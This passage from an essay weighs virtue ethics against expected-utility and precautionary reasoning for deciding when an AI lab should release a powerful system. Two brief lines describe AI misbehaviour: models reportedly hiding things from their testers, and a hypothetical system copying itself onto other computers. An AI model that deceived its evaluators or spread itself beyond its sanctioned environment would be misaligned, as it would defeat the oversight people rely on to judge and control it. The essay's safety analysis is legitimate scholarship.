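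Whether someone applies these points well depends on how she describes her situation to herself. Athanassoulis and Ross imagine a woman in a café who puts her handbag on the floor, where a thief takes it. She can say "I lost my handbag" or "my handbag was stolen". Both are true, but the first draws attention to her carelessness and the second to the thief's wrongdoing. Similarly, executives can say that a rival forced them to release a system early, or that they chose to release it before the tests were finished. A person with practical wisdom notices which description makes her look better and considers the other one too.

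Their account has a gap when applied to AI. The third condition is that the chooser can roughly estimate the odds, which she cannot do under deep uncertainty. A laboratory in that position would therefore not be taking a risk in their sense. The questions about consent, reasons and fairness still apply, because none of them depends on a probability. The generalization about likely harms is harder to apply, since nobody can say what a laboratory should have expected if nobody knows the odds.

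### Judgement without reliable odds

In *Technology Assessment between Risk, Uncertainty and Ignorance*, the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand (2012) discusses how practical wisdom can supplement rules without replacing them. She thinks people need general rules for weighing good and bad consequences, but that in several places these rules don't settle the decision and somebody has to use judgement.

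One such place is the decision horizon, or how far ahead and how widely to look. A wide horizon takes in more of the real situation but soon becomes too complicated for people to handle. Another is the list of options, which is rarely complete. A decider can postpone the choice in the hope of finding better options, settle it permanently, or adopt a provisional solution while she keeps looking. Hillerbrand warns that postponing is a distinct option only if doing nothing is not already a decision. A government that waits for better technology before dealing with climate change may act too late.

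Decision makers also need judgement to tell whether an estimate is good enough to calculate with. Hillerbrand would treat the decision as one with known probabilities if it is, and prefers maximin if it isn't. Her example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first Reactor Safety Study, from 1975, whose methods many critics doubted and later studies partly corrected. She also thinks an experienced specialist's guess can be more reliable than a frequency from an oversimplified computer model.

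In the release example, the decision can depend entirely on this last judgement. The laboratory calculates and delays the release if it trusts its figure of 0.1% for *p*₂, and otherwise follows maximin and shelves it. It could make the choice less stark by using a range of probabilities, but the example still shows why character matters even to someone who likes rules. The engineers who produced the figure are often best able to judge whether it is reliable, and they may be hoping for a release. Hillerbrand therefore says that specialist knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, and that specialists must also be willing to use it on moral grounds.

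The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2016) gives a more general reason to rely on character in *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to her book *Technology and the Virtues*. She argues that technology now changes society so quickly, and in so many ways at once, that people can hardly foresee the conditions they will live in, a problem she calls "acute technosocial opacity". Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their followers' children would face much the same moral problems as their parents. Today, she says, a utilitarian cannot assign reliable probabilities to the results of a new technology, and a Kantian, who must ask whether she could will everyone to act on her principle, cannot picture the world that would result.

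Vallor therefore proposes a set of "technomoral" virtues, which adapt Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ideas to modern technology. She compares them to a blind man's cane, which helps him move through surroundings he cannot see. The comparison suits a gradual release, in which a developer gives a system to a few users and watches what happens before going further. It suits a single irreversible launch less well, because the virtues can help there only if the developer stops to check for danger first.

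### Humility

*Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a summary of her book, quotes her definitions of the twelve virtues on her list. Humility begins with recognizing "the real limits of our technological knowledge and ability". It also includes wonder at the universe's power to surprise people and giving up the blind faith that new technology always brings more control.

Aristotle lists "undue humility" as a fault, opposite to empty vanity, with proper pride between them. But he is writing about honor, and someone can take proper pride in her work while knowing how little of it she understands. His model of a virtue between two faults is still useful for thinking about humility, because people can misjudge their own knowledge in two directions. An arrogant developer treats the absence of bad test results as proof of safety, while an overly humble one ignores good evidence because nobody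 can be certain of anything, or defers to whoever sounds most confident.

The philosopher of science Ian James Kidd gives a more detailed account, in which humble people recognize that confidence in a claim depends on having the right specialized knowledge, being able to do the practical work of checking the claim, and having access to the things it is about. A laboratory might have excellent engineers but be unable to check a claim properly because it cannot spare enough computing power for its testers. An outside critic might have the knowledge but lack access to the AI system.

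The laboratory in the release example puts *p*₂ at 0.1% and its critic puts it at 10%. Someone maximizing expected utility can average the two figures straight away. A humble developer would first ask why they differ by a factor of a hundred. She would ask what the critic knows that she does not, and what she would expect to see if the laboratory's tests were missing something. Her most obvious step is to give outside testers full access to the system and let them publish what they find without the laboratory's approval.

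Humility is not always a reason for caution, because the laboratory also knows little about its rivals or about how many people would suffer if it waited. It is particularly easy to be arrogant about rivals. A developer who says that a dangerous system is better in her hands than in anyone else's may be right, but most of her competitors probably believe the same about themselves. A humble developer would want evidence for the assumption, made in the variant with a rival, that going ahead would forestall the rival.

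### Courage

According to Aristotle, the courageous person fears and faces the right things, for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time. The coward fears too much and too many things, and tends to despair. The rash person is too confident about things that really are terrible. He adds that rash people are often boastful and only imitate courage. They are eager for danger before it arrives but back away once it does, while brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when it is time to act.

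Aristotle reserves courage in the strict sense for facing death in battle, which does not easily cover an executive who risks a fall in the share price. Vallor's broader definition, a reliable disposition to "intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of new technology, fits a developer better. The older meaning is still useful because it involves putting one's own life in danger. A laboratory that releases a powerful system mostly endangers other people, and willingness to do that is not courage, even if it takes nerve.

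Aristotle's descriptions of false courage apply well to AI companies. He says that people who have won many battles are confident because they think nothing can hurt them. A laboratory that has released ten systems without a disaster may feel the same. He also describes professional soldiers who seem brave because they have learned how many alarms in war are empty. Engineers who have seen many warnings about AI come to nothing might treat the next one as empty too. He also includes people who do not know the danger, such as the soldiers of Argos, who attacked the Spartans after mistaking them for the less formidable Sicyonians and fled when they found out. An executive whose staff keep bad test results from her is in much the same position.

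In Aristotle's view, someone who dies to escape poverty or heartbreak is not brave, because he is running away from something painful. An executive who releases an AI system because she can no longer bear the pressure from investors is also running away, even if her decision looks bold.

Philosophers disagree about whether a brave person feels fear. Most modern virtue theorists think it is appropriate to fear a real danger if one can overcome the fear when necessary. Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, disputes this and defends fearlessness as a virtue. The dispute may matter less to a laboratory than it seems, because a fearless person can respond to a danger as well as a frightened one, and both must notice it first.

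Courage means facing the right danger, which can require either releasing an AI system or waiting. Suppose outside testers have found no serious problem with a medical system, and people are dying of diseases it could help to treat. The laboratory hesitates because everyone will blame it for any harm the system does, and nobody will blame it for deaths during the wait. Releasing the system would then take courage. In another case, the tests are worrying, but a delay would lose the laboratory its lead and a great deal of money, so the courageous choice is to wait.

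Courage can also mean dissenting. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An engineer with that worry might lose her job by telling the board. It would be cowardly to say nothing only because she fears for her career, and rash to publish the details of a dangerous system to prove her point. The courageous action between these extremes depends on her position, just as the right amount of food for Milo depended on his needs. A junior engineer might begin with a written objection, while a board member can vote against the release.

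In all these cases a developer can ask herself what she is really afraid of, and whether it is the greatest danger she faces. Courage nearly always requires her to report a failed test promptly to the people who can stop the release, even if she expects them to be furious.

### Prudence

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas divides prudence into eight parts in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). The questions in the last column apply these parts to a laboratory.

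| Part of prudence | What Aquinas means by it | A question for a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Learning from experience what usually happens | What went wrong after earlier releases? |
| Understanding | Judging rightly what the aim is in this case | What is this release for? |
| Docility | Willingness to learn from others | Who knows more about this than we do? |
| Shrewdness | Guessing quickly and well | Who could respond if something went wrong tonight? |
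| Reason | Applying general principles properly to a particular case | Do the tests really support our conclusion? |
| Foresight | Directing present actions towards a future end | What will we do at the end of a delay? |
| Circumspection | Checking that a good plan suits the circumstances | Would our plan still work with a rival close behind? |
| Caution | Guarding against harm that comes mixed with good | What could go wrong because the system is so useful? |

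Aquinas considers foresight the principal part of prudence, which the other parts serve. One of these is docility, or willingness to learn from others, which he defends because practical matters vary endlessly and no one person can consider them all. He thinks even learned people need to be taught, but may neglect good advice out of laziness or despise it out of pride. The teachers he has in mind are mainly old and experienced people. In AI, the people with useful experience may instead be specialists in other dangerous technologies, or a company's own junior staff.

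He explains circumspection with an example from love. Showing affection is normally a good way to win someone's affection, but it fails if the other person suspects flattery. Similarly, publishing the results of safety tests is usually good practice, but a laboratory should reconsider if the results include instructions for causing harm.

Aquinas acknowledges that caution has limits. People can foresee common harms and take precautions against them, but chance harms are infinite in number, so nobody can guard against each one. A prudent person can still prepare for surprises and so suffer less from them. A laboratory would do this by deciding before the release how to contain a failure that nobody had predicted. It could start with few users, make sure it can switch the system off, and rehearse doing so. This is sound advice for failures that come in degrees, but it helps much less with the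 −10,000 in the release example, where the harm is complete before anyone can respond.

Prudence is an intellectual virtue, so Aristotle does not place it between two faults as he does courage, but people can still fall short of it by acting before they have thought or by deliberating until it is too late to choose. Aquinas allows for quick judgement when there is no time for anything else, and a laboratory that discovered its system copying itself to other computers would have to act within minutes. Cleverness in pursuit of the wrong end is a different failing, as when a company carefully times its safety announcements to please investors.

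### The release example as a deliberation

A laboratory director with all three virtues would ask what the release is for before choosing a row in the original decision table. Suppose the system would speed up medical research and the company also needs the money. Medical progress is a good reason to accept some risk, but money for shareholders is a poor reason to endanger people who will never receive any of it. The table gives a safe release a value of 100 without showing how much comes from the medical benefit and how much from the money. If the laboratory could get most of the medical benefit from a less capable and safer system, the case for releasing this one would be much weaker.

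Then she would ask where the probabilities came from. If the 0.1% figure for *p*₂ came from engineers who own shares in the company, and the critic who says 10% has never had access to the system, she has reason to doubt both. She would want to know why the engineers and the critic disagree before relying on either number or their average.

The table also assumes that the laboratory will spend a year of delay on testing that finds every fault in the middle column. A laboratory could easily announce a delay, move its best testers to the next system and release this one unchanged a year later. The expected utility would then be

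0.989 × 90 − 0.011 × 10,000 ≈ −21

which is worse than the −11.1 for releasing immediately. A delay is only as good as what the laboratory does with it, so the director would ask who will do the testing, with what resources, and whether anyone will act on a bad result.

She would also think about the people who bear the risk. She cannot ask everyone on Earth for permission, but she could publish what the laboratory knows and give a public body the power to refuse the release. People who would suffer from the delay matter too. If patients are waiting for a treatment that the system could help find, she might let a few hospitals use it under supervision, which is not an option in the table. Whether that would be wise depends on whether the system could cause a catastrophe even with a few users, which the table also omits.

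Given facts like these, she would probably decide on a conditional delay. The laboratory would hold the system back for a year and release it only if independent testers with full access were satisfied. If the critic was right, or if nobody could devise a test for the kind of fault he feared, the laboratory would shelve the system. Someone who did not stand to profit would judge whether the conditions had been met.

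A conditional delay differs from the middle row of the table, in which the laboratory always releases the system at the end of the year. To see how much this matters, suppose again that the laboratory's estimate of *p*₂ has a 90% chance of being right and the critic's a 10% chance. Delaying and then releasing regardless has an expected utility of about −20, so shelving immediately would be better. Now suppose that the year's work will show who is right, and that the laboratory will shelve the system if it is the critic. The expected utility is then

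0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 72

Real tests would be less conclusive, so the true figure would be lower. Someone who maximizes expected utility would also choose the conditional delay if it were among her options. The virtues help the director think of it, and they make her more likely to keep to the conditions when a competitor has just launched something similar. If the laboratory would release anyway, the expected utility is −20 again.

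The deliberation usually ends this way because each simpler option is hard to reconcile with one of the virtues. If the laboratory released the system immediately, it would accept a known danger that it could mostly remove by giving up a tenth of the benefit, and a humble person who took that danger seriously would be unlikely to do that. If it shelved the system for good, it would give up a large benefit before finding out whether the danger was real, which could be cowardice. Waiting indefinitely would be imprudent because it has no end in view.

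Different facts would lead to a different choice. If the laboratory could learn nothing from further testing, and there was good evidence that a rival would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the director might release the system now. At *r* = 1%, releasing it has an expected utility of −11.1, compared with −100 for shelving it and about −21 for an idle delay. If she knew that her colleagues would ignore a failed test, she should press them to shelve the system at once, because the conditions would have no effect.

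The director could deliberate well and still have reason to regret the deaths of patients during the delay, just as Williams's lorry driver regrets running over a child through no fault of his own. If she lost the argument and the board voted to release the system immediately, she would have to decide whether to stay and keep objecting, warn a regulator or resign. Resigning would keep her from taking part in the release, but it might also remove the only board member who would have insisted on switching the system off.

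## Whether virtue can tell a laboratory or a regulator what to do

Unlike many real decision-makers, the director in the release example was one person who wanted to choose well and didn't have to prove it. A company contains many people with different aims, and a regulator's decisions have to make sense to people who may challenge them in court. The one direct debate about whether virtue or precaution should guide decisions on a new technology concerned artificial cells.

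### Courage or precaution with artificial cells

Protocells are tiny entities that assemble themselves from simple chemicals, keep renewing themselves and evolve. *The ethics of protocells* (Bedau and Parke, 2009) brought together sixteen essays about them while several teams were racing to make one. Supporters hoped for new medicines and materials, while critics feared that the cells would escape, multiply and harm people or the environment.

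In an essay on the ethics of protocells, Mark Bedau and Mark Triant dismiss the complaint that making life is unnatural and turn to the consequences, which they think nobody can foresee. They reject the precautionary principle for what they call "decisions in the dark" because it leaves too little room for deciding and acting virtuously, and they recommend courage instead. Sullins (2012), in *Mark A. Bedau and Emily C. Parke (eds): The Ethics of Protocells*, explains that they mean courage in Aristotle's sense, a "resolute and careful step forward" and not a foolhardy rush.

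The Online Ethics Center's *Readings*, notes for a university course, summarize the advice as being courageous about risk when the potential benefits are substantial, and ask students whether the consequences are really so hard to foresee. The argument is weak on this point because the advice depends on knowing that the benefits will be substantial. Nobody can know that if the consequences are unforeseeable, and anyone who can estimate the benefits can probably say something about the dangers too.

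Bedau took a milder position in another chapter of the book, written with Emily Parke. According to Sullins, they thought the precautionary principle could justify strong oversight of protocell research but not abandoning it. Most defenders of precaution would accept a careful step under strong oversight.

Per Sandin tried to keep the precautionary principle but base it on virtue. In *The Precautionary Principle*, he had already tied precaution to what an agent does intentionally. In his chapter on protocells, he suggested reading the principle as an instruction to do what a cautious person would do in the circumstances, and nothing else.

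Holm (2019), in *Deciding in the Dark*, finds both proposals unclear as advice to regulators. He thinks Bedau and Triant's real complaint is that the precautionary principle contradicts itself, and that Steel's version answers this well with its test of consistency, though he worries that contradictions could reappear within Steel's account. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, also doubts that virtue is the right basis for policy. He would judge a policy by its options, evidence and likely results, and by how well people made the decision, more than by their personal qualities.

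Holm's criticism seems right about Sandin's wording. A regulator who asks what a cautious person would do with the system in the release example could answer "delay" or "shelve", and would need a fuller description of caution to choose between them. Steel's version similarly leaves the safety target open, but once a regulator sets a target of 0.5%, everyone can see which options meet it.

### What carries over to AI

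*Policy on Synthetic Biology* describes the field as a "threshold technology", one that enables uses nobody can predict. The description also fits general-purpose AI. In both fields, developers are racing each other, and holding back may lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented.

Official bodies have already tried to apply the language of virtue to emerging technologies. An American presidential commission on bioethics reported on synthetic biology in 2010 and, according to *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*, meant its principles to be useful for emerging technologies in general. One of its phrases was "prudent vigilance", and the Online Ethics Center asks students whether that is precautionary enough. Nobody can tell from the phrase alone, because an agency would still have to decide what to watch for, how often to look, and what finding would make it stop the work.

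The comparison with protocells fails in two respects. First, Bedau and Triant were writing about something that did not yet exist, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to release an AI system already has the system and can study it for a year. The laboratory therefore faces less uncertainty, although some AI models, according to Mills's sources, hide things from the people testing them, and cells do not. Second, researchers can begin work on protocells in a sealed laboratory, but releasing an AI system to millions of people is a very large step. Courage in Bedau and Triant's sense therefore supports the year of testing, or a small trial, better than it supports immediate release.

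### Can every rival call itself prudent?

Suppose three directors face the release example with the default probabilities. One releases the system and says that it took courage to ignore the alarmists. Another delays the release and calls this prudent. The third shelves the system out of humility about what the tests can show. If directors can describe every option in the table as virtuous, virtue words seem to help them praise a decision they have already made but not make one.

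Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading modern virtue ethicist, answers such objections by saying that each virtue supplies an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and each vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is greedy". These words have fairly definite meanings, and people can misuse them. The director who released the system had heard that a critic put *p*₂ at 10%. If she never asked him why and never let him examine the system, she was not humble about her knowledge, and her boldness looks more like rashness. An outsider could establish this without knowing whether the system was safe.

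The reply works well for what a director does before choosing, but less well for the choice itself. Two directors who have consulted the critic, disclosed their interests and finished the tests might still disagree about whether to shelve.

Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, consider fish and insects, which may or may not be able to suffer. Deriving specific duties from that possibility requires estimating how likely the animals are to suffer, how badly, how many there are, and what other good the same effort could do. They think these estimates are often too uncertain to support a particular action, but that a decent person would still notice the animals and take their possible suffering into account. They present this virtue of precaution as an addition to rules about action. It applies to more situations than the rules do but,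 as they acknowledge, gives less specific guidance.

They also find that precaution can support definite actions when it takes little time or money. One entomologist had his students anaesthetize insects before experiments, which took a few extra minutes. Replacing a lawn with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there is harder to justify, because the time and money could do good elsewhere. A laboratory can use the same distinction. Keeping a full record of what its system does takes little time or money, so a cautious developer has little reason not to do it. Shelving the system for good is expensive, and the virtue of caution alone does not settle whether to do it.

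People can also misuse the other approaches. A director who wants to delay can put *p*₂ at 0.5%, and one who wants to shelve can put it at 1.5%. The cut-off is about 0.9%, so both are following the expected utility formula. The formula still has an advantage, because each director must state a number that critics can challenge. A director who says only that she was prudent gives them much less to examine.

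### Character, hurry and organizations

Another objection is that people may not have the stable characters that virtue ethics requires. The philosopher John Doris made this case in *Lack of Character* (2002), drawing on experiments in social psychology. In one, from 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the eight students who thought they had time to spare offered help, but only one of the ten who thought they were late did. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference to whether they helped.

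Doris concludes that people seldom have broad traits, such as compassion or courage, that hold across all kinds of situations. They have narrower ones, so someone may be brave in a storm at sea and timid in a meeting. If he is right, a regulator who knows that an executive is honest with her investors can infer little about how honest she will be with safety testers.

One experiment with so few students cannot prove much about character, and those in a hurry may have felt torn between helping the man and getting to the researcher who was waiting for them. Virtue ethicists also reply that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. Even if most people failed such tests, it would still be true that a virtuous person would stop. This defends virtue as an ideal, but it is little help to a regulator, who has to deal with the people who run laboratories and are often in a hurry themselves.

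Doris imagines a married person whose spouse is away and who gets a dinner invitation from a colleague after a long flirtation. She may accept if she trusts her character to keep her faithful. Doris advises her to decline, because she can control whether she goes to dinner better than what she does after the wine. The equivalent for a laboratory is to avoid announcing a launch date before the safety tests are complete.

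The objection becomes harder to answer when an organization is making the decision. Good people can make up a company that behaves badly. Suppose engineers' warnings have to pass through five managers to reach the board, and each manager passes on 80% of the warnings she receives and honestly judges the rest to be unimportant. Only 0.8⁵, or about a third, will reach the board, even if none of the managers is a coward or a liar. A company can also change quickly when a few senior people leave, so it is hard to say that it has a settled character.

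In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, Ralph Wedgwood suggests a way around this problem. He points out that people call both acts and persons just, generous or courageous. Someone can do a just thing by luck or for a wicked purpose. So a regulator can ask whether a release treats people unjustly without first deciding whether a company can have a character.

This helps a regulator judge a single release but not predict the next one. *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk* maintains that we cannot call a risk reasonable without considering the character of the people who took it. Munthe would rather consider their options and evidence. Both views are partly right, because the evidence often comes from the people whose conduct is in question. A regulator that relies on a company's own tests has reason to ask whether the company's staff report bad results and what happened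 to the last person who did. These questions are about the company's habits, which an organization can have even if it has no character in Aristotle's sense.

### Checking someone else's judgement

A regulator cannot check an act of judgement by redoing it, as it could a calculation. An outsider who sees a case differently may have no way to tell practical wisdom from error or self-interest.

van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that calculations can also fail to justify a decision. He is concerned with people who do not know which moral theory is right. A popular proposal tells them to give each theory a probability, score every option under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. He illustrates it with a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic:

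| | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The full lockdown comes first. If the government replaces the scores with rankings, the partial lockdown comes first instead. Van de Poel doubts that anyone can compare such scores across moral theories. He also thinks that a government could not justify closing every school by citing the total, because it owes citizens reasons and the total does not show how the reasons behind the three theories combine.

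He therefore asks that decisions about risk be at least "weakly justifiable". The decision-maker must be able to state her moral reasons and explain why she believes that, on balance, they support the choice. She does not need to have found the objectively right answer, because nobody can demand that under uncertainty.

A judgement based on virtue can meet this standard. The director could explain that she delayed because a year of testing would remove most of the danger while losing a tenth of the benefit, and because the people at risk had never agreed to bear that risk. Outsiders can check whether she will use the year for testing, and can dispute how much weight she gave to consent. They should not accept "We are careful people" as a reason of this kind.

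The standard is also weak in that it depends on what the decider believes, so a director who has sincerely talked herself into an early release can meet it. A regulator should also want her to state her reasons before she knows the test results.

Van de Poel proposes deliberation in place of the weighted total. He treats moral theories as sources of different reasons that may all apply to a case, and wants people to consider their moral uncertainty from the start instead of adding it at the end. That uncertainty may give them reason to learn more before deciding, or to prefer a decision they can adjust later.

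One method he suggests is Hansson's hypothetical retrospection. The person deciding imagines each way her choice could turn out and asks whether she could defend the choice afterwards. In the release example, if the laboratory released the system immediately and a fault that a year of testing would have found caused a catastrophe, the laboratory could hardly defend itself. If it delayed and the tests missed the fault, it would have a better defense, though survivors might ask why it released the system at all. If it shelved a safe system, it would have to answer to patients the system might have saved.

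Van de Poel proposes that decision-makers judge each outcome by several moral theories and try to avoid any outcome that is unacceptable under even one credible theory. This comes close to giving each theory a veto. He objects to using maximin across theories because it makes the lockdown decision depend on the libertarian view, which has a probability of only 20%, and his own proposal seems open to the same complaint. He admits that sometimes no option will be acceptable under every credible theory, in which case decision-makers look for the least unacceptable one, and he does not claim to have worked out a full alternative. His list of approaches to acceptable risk omits virtue ethics, although this kind of deliberation needs people who will imagine the bad outcomes honestly.

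### Putting virtues into a formula

Wedgwood, by contrast, builds the virtues into decision theory. He first rejects the simpler idea that people should minimize the expected wrongness of their actions. Suppose Alice is almost certain that Bill has ordered an attack on her life, and she can survive only by killing him and using his body as a shield. She would certainly wrong nobody by letting herself die, but she might wrong Bill by killing him, since he could be innocent. Minimizing expected wrongness would therefore forbid self-defense whenever there was any doubt about the attacker's guilt. By the same reasoning, a laboratory would have to shelve any system with the slightest chance of harming people, if shelving it wronged nobody.

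Wedgwood instead scores each act on several virtues, such as justice and beneficence, and measures how far it falls short of the best available act on each one. An act's expected overall degree of vice is

OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ × Vᵢ(A, *w*) × P(*w* | A)

where Vᵢ(A, *w*) is how badly act A falls short on virtue *i* if the world is in state *w*, P(*w* | A) is the probability of that state given the act, and αᵢ is the weight of the virtue. The best act has the lowest total. If Alice is 90% sure of Bill's guilt, killing him has an expected injustice of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Letting herself die scores 10 for lack of proper self-love, which Wedgwood counts as a virtue and calls prudence, in an older sense of the word. She therefore has most reason to defend herself. A saintly person could give self-love less weight and sacrifice herself, and she would do no wrong either.

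The release example fits this formula if an act's injustice is the harm that the laboratory's system does, and its failure to help is the benefit it gives up compared with the best option in each state:

| | Expected injustice | Expected failure to help | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 110 | 0.9 | 110.9 |
| Delay a year | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| Shelve | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

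With equal weights, the options rank as they do under expected utility, because the scores come from the same table. Delaying ranks first as long as injustice has between about 0.09 and 9 times the weight of failing to help, so two directors could differ a hundredfold over the relative importance of justice and still agree to delay.

Wedgwood thinks a range of weights is reasonable. Roughly, an act is wrong only if it is morally worse than every act that is best on some reasonable weighting. If the reasonable weights for injustice run from 1 to 20, the theory rules out releasing the system now as wrong, but permits the laboratory either to delay it or to shelve it.

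The laboratory also has to decide what counts as an injustice. Wedgwood is inclined to say that exposing someone to an unacceptable risk violates her rights even if no harm results. A laboratory that agreed would have to consider whether releasing a system that might be dangerous was unjust even if the system turned out to be safe, a case that scores zero in the table.

Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, raises four questions about Wedgwood's theory, including why it defines wrongness by comparing acts across many weightings and whether irrationality should be defined the same way.

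Wedgwood also asks about virtues that nobody should ever trade against each other. His example is a judge who speaks more eloquently when she announces guilty verdicts, which should not count even slightly towards convicting someone. Some virtue ethicists say that in such cases justice silences the other consideration instead of outweighing it. Wedgwood can accept that her eloquence gives her no reason to convict, but he rules out giving one virtue infinitely more weight than the rest. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify gambling with humanity's survival will disagree with him.

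Egan's third question is whether the theory has much to do with virtue, since the same formula would work for any set of values that can conflict, such as cost, speed and beauty. The formula does seem to be that general, which limits what the theory achieves. A director could fill in the table carelessly or dishonestly and still follow the formula, and the formula will not help her find an option she has left off her list, such as the conditional delay.

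His last question concerns P(*w* | A), the probability of a state given the act. Suppose laboratories with excellent engineers tend to release early because their staff are confident. A director who released early would then have some evidence that her engineers were excellent and the system safe. Releasing would therefore score better under the formula, although it does nothing to make the system safer. Decision theorists have long argued about whether such evidence should count, and Egan suspects that the argument will recur for each virtue. It is sensible for a laboratory to ignore encouraging evidence that its own choice would create.

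### When a prudent decider accepts a fixed rule

Doris's advice about the dinner invitation gives a virtue ethicist a good reason to use rules. A prudent person who expects to judge badly under pressure can decide in advance, while she is calm, and make it hard for herself to change her mind.

The conditional delay shows when this is worthwhile. Its expected utility was about 71.9, provided that the director always shelved the system if the critic proved right about *p*₂. Suppose, however, that there is a probability *g* that she will give in to pressure and release it anyway. Releasing in that case has an expected utility of −919, and it arises a tenth of the time, so relying on her judgement is worth

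71.9 − 91.9 × *g*

The alternative is a rule that she cannot override, under which certain test results automatically stop the release. Suppose the rule would also stop a fraction *f* of the systems that she would rightly have released. The rule is worth 71.9 × (1 − *f*), which is better than relying on her judgement when *f* is less than about 1.28 × *g*. If there is a 20% chance that she would give in, she should accept the rule even if it wrongly stops a quarter of the good systems. If the chance is only 2%, the rule is better only if it wrongly stops less than about 2.6% of them.

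The calculation depends on an honest estimate of *g*, and the people most likely to give in may be the most confident that they won't. A humble director would therefore favor rules more often than her opinion of herself would suggest. To estimate *g*, she can look at how she and her colleagues behaved the last time a test threatened a deadline.

There are other reasons to accept a rule. A rule can guide a laboratory in an emergency that leaves no time for deliberation. Outsiders can also check more easily whether the laboratory has kept to a rule than whether it has judged well. Rivals may hold back if they can count on the laboratory to do the same, but they have little reason to rely on its promise to be prudent. Regulators must also treat companies alike, and a company with good lawyers can argue at length about a standard such as "reasonable care".

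A fixed rule suits familiar situations better than new ones. Aristotle compares good judgement about the law to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Laws are general, he says, and someone has to correct them in cases the lawmaker did not foresee. A rule for AI systems could need the same correction. Suppose the critic proves right and the rule requires the laboratory to shelve its system, but there is now strong evidence that a rival will otherwise cause a catastrophe. If going ahead would forestall the rival, shelving is the worse choice once *r*, the probability that the rival causes the catastrophe, is above about 9%.

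The laboratory could write into the rule an exception for when a dangerous rival is close behind, but a director under pressure to release will be quick to believe that one is. As with the conditional delay, someone with nothing to gain from the release should decide whether the exception applies. The laboratory would also need a way to improve the rule as it learned more. It could let the board amend the rule only for systems that the laboratory has not yet begun to train, so that nobody can change the rule to release the current system.

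## How fast to deploy: where the approaches agree and where they part

The threat of a rival changes what nearly every approach recommends. The table shows which option each approach selects in the release example under three sets of assumptions. The first column uses the default probabilities. The second sets *p*₂, the chance of a fault that testing would miss, to 2%. The third adds a rival that has a 3% chance (*r*) of causing the catastrophe if the laboratory shelves its system.

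| | Default, no rival | *p*₂ = 2%, no rival | *p*₂ = 2%, *r* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Delay | Shelve | Delay |
| Maximin | Shelve | Shelve | No preference |
| Minimax regret | Shelve | Shelve | Delay, narrowly |
| Weak precaution | Any option | Any option | Any option |
| Proportionate precaution (target 0.5%) | Delay | Shelve | Delay, after loosening the target to 2% |
| Strong precaution | Shelve | Shelve | No option allowed |
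| Humility, courage and prudence | Delay, with conditions | Shelve, unless better tests are within reach | Delay, with conditions, and try to get the rival to stop |

With *p*₂ at 2%, delaying has an expected utility of about −112 and shelving the system has a utility of 0, so a laboratory that maximizes expected utility shelves it. With the rival, the value of shelving falls to −300, and delay becomes the least bad option. The table has no row for robust satisficing because its result depends on what the laboratory counts as good enough.

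The last row is a judgement about what the virtuous director would do, and other people might fill it in differently. If *p*₂ were 2% and no test could lower it, she would have little reason to expose billions of people to that risk. With a rival close behind, she would look for an option that the table omits, such as both laboratories shelving their systems, which would give a result of 0 instead of −112.

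### When a rival is a reason and when it is an excuse

A person of good character can consider what a rival would do. If shelving her system would let a rival's system kill people, and she shelved it only to avoid doing harm herself, she would be putting her innocence above their lives. Leading figures in the industry use this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him.

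The −112 for delay is based on the assumption that going ahead would forestall the rival. If the probability that it would is *h*, delaying is worth about −112 − 297 × (1 − *h*) in the last column of the table. Shelving is worth −300, so delay is better only if *h* is above about 37%. Few people who use the argument explain how releasing one system stops another company from building its own.

There is some reason to think *h* is low. Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. If they are right, an American laboratory that goes ahead creates part of the danger it cites as its reason for doing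 so.

Every laboratory can also make the same argument about the others. Suppose five laboratories each put the risk from their own system at 2% and the risk from any competitor's at 3%. They cannot all be right, since each of them is one of the competitors. If all five go ahead and the true risk is 2% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, compared with zero if all five stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead but all would be better off if all held back. The 2026 Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies.

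An executive's response to an offer to stop together is probably the best evidence of whether a rival is her real reason for continuing or an excuse. She would welcome the offer if the rival were her real reason, and would already have been trying to arrange a joint stop, but if the rival were an excuse she would find another reason to continue. It also suggests an excuse if she has never tried to find out how dangerous the rival's system is, or if she would laugh at the same argument from the rival.

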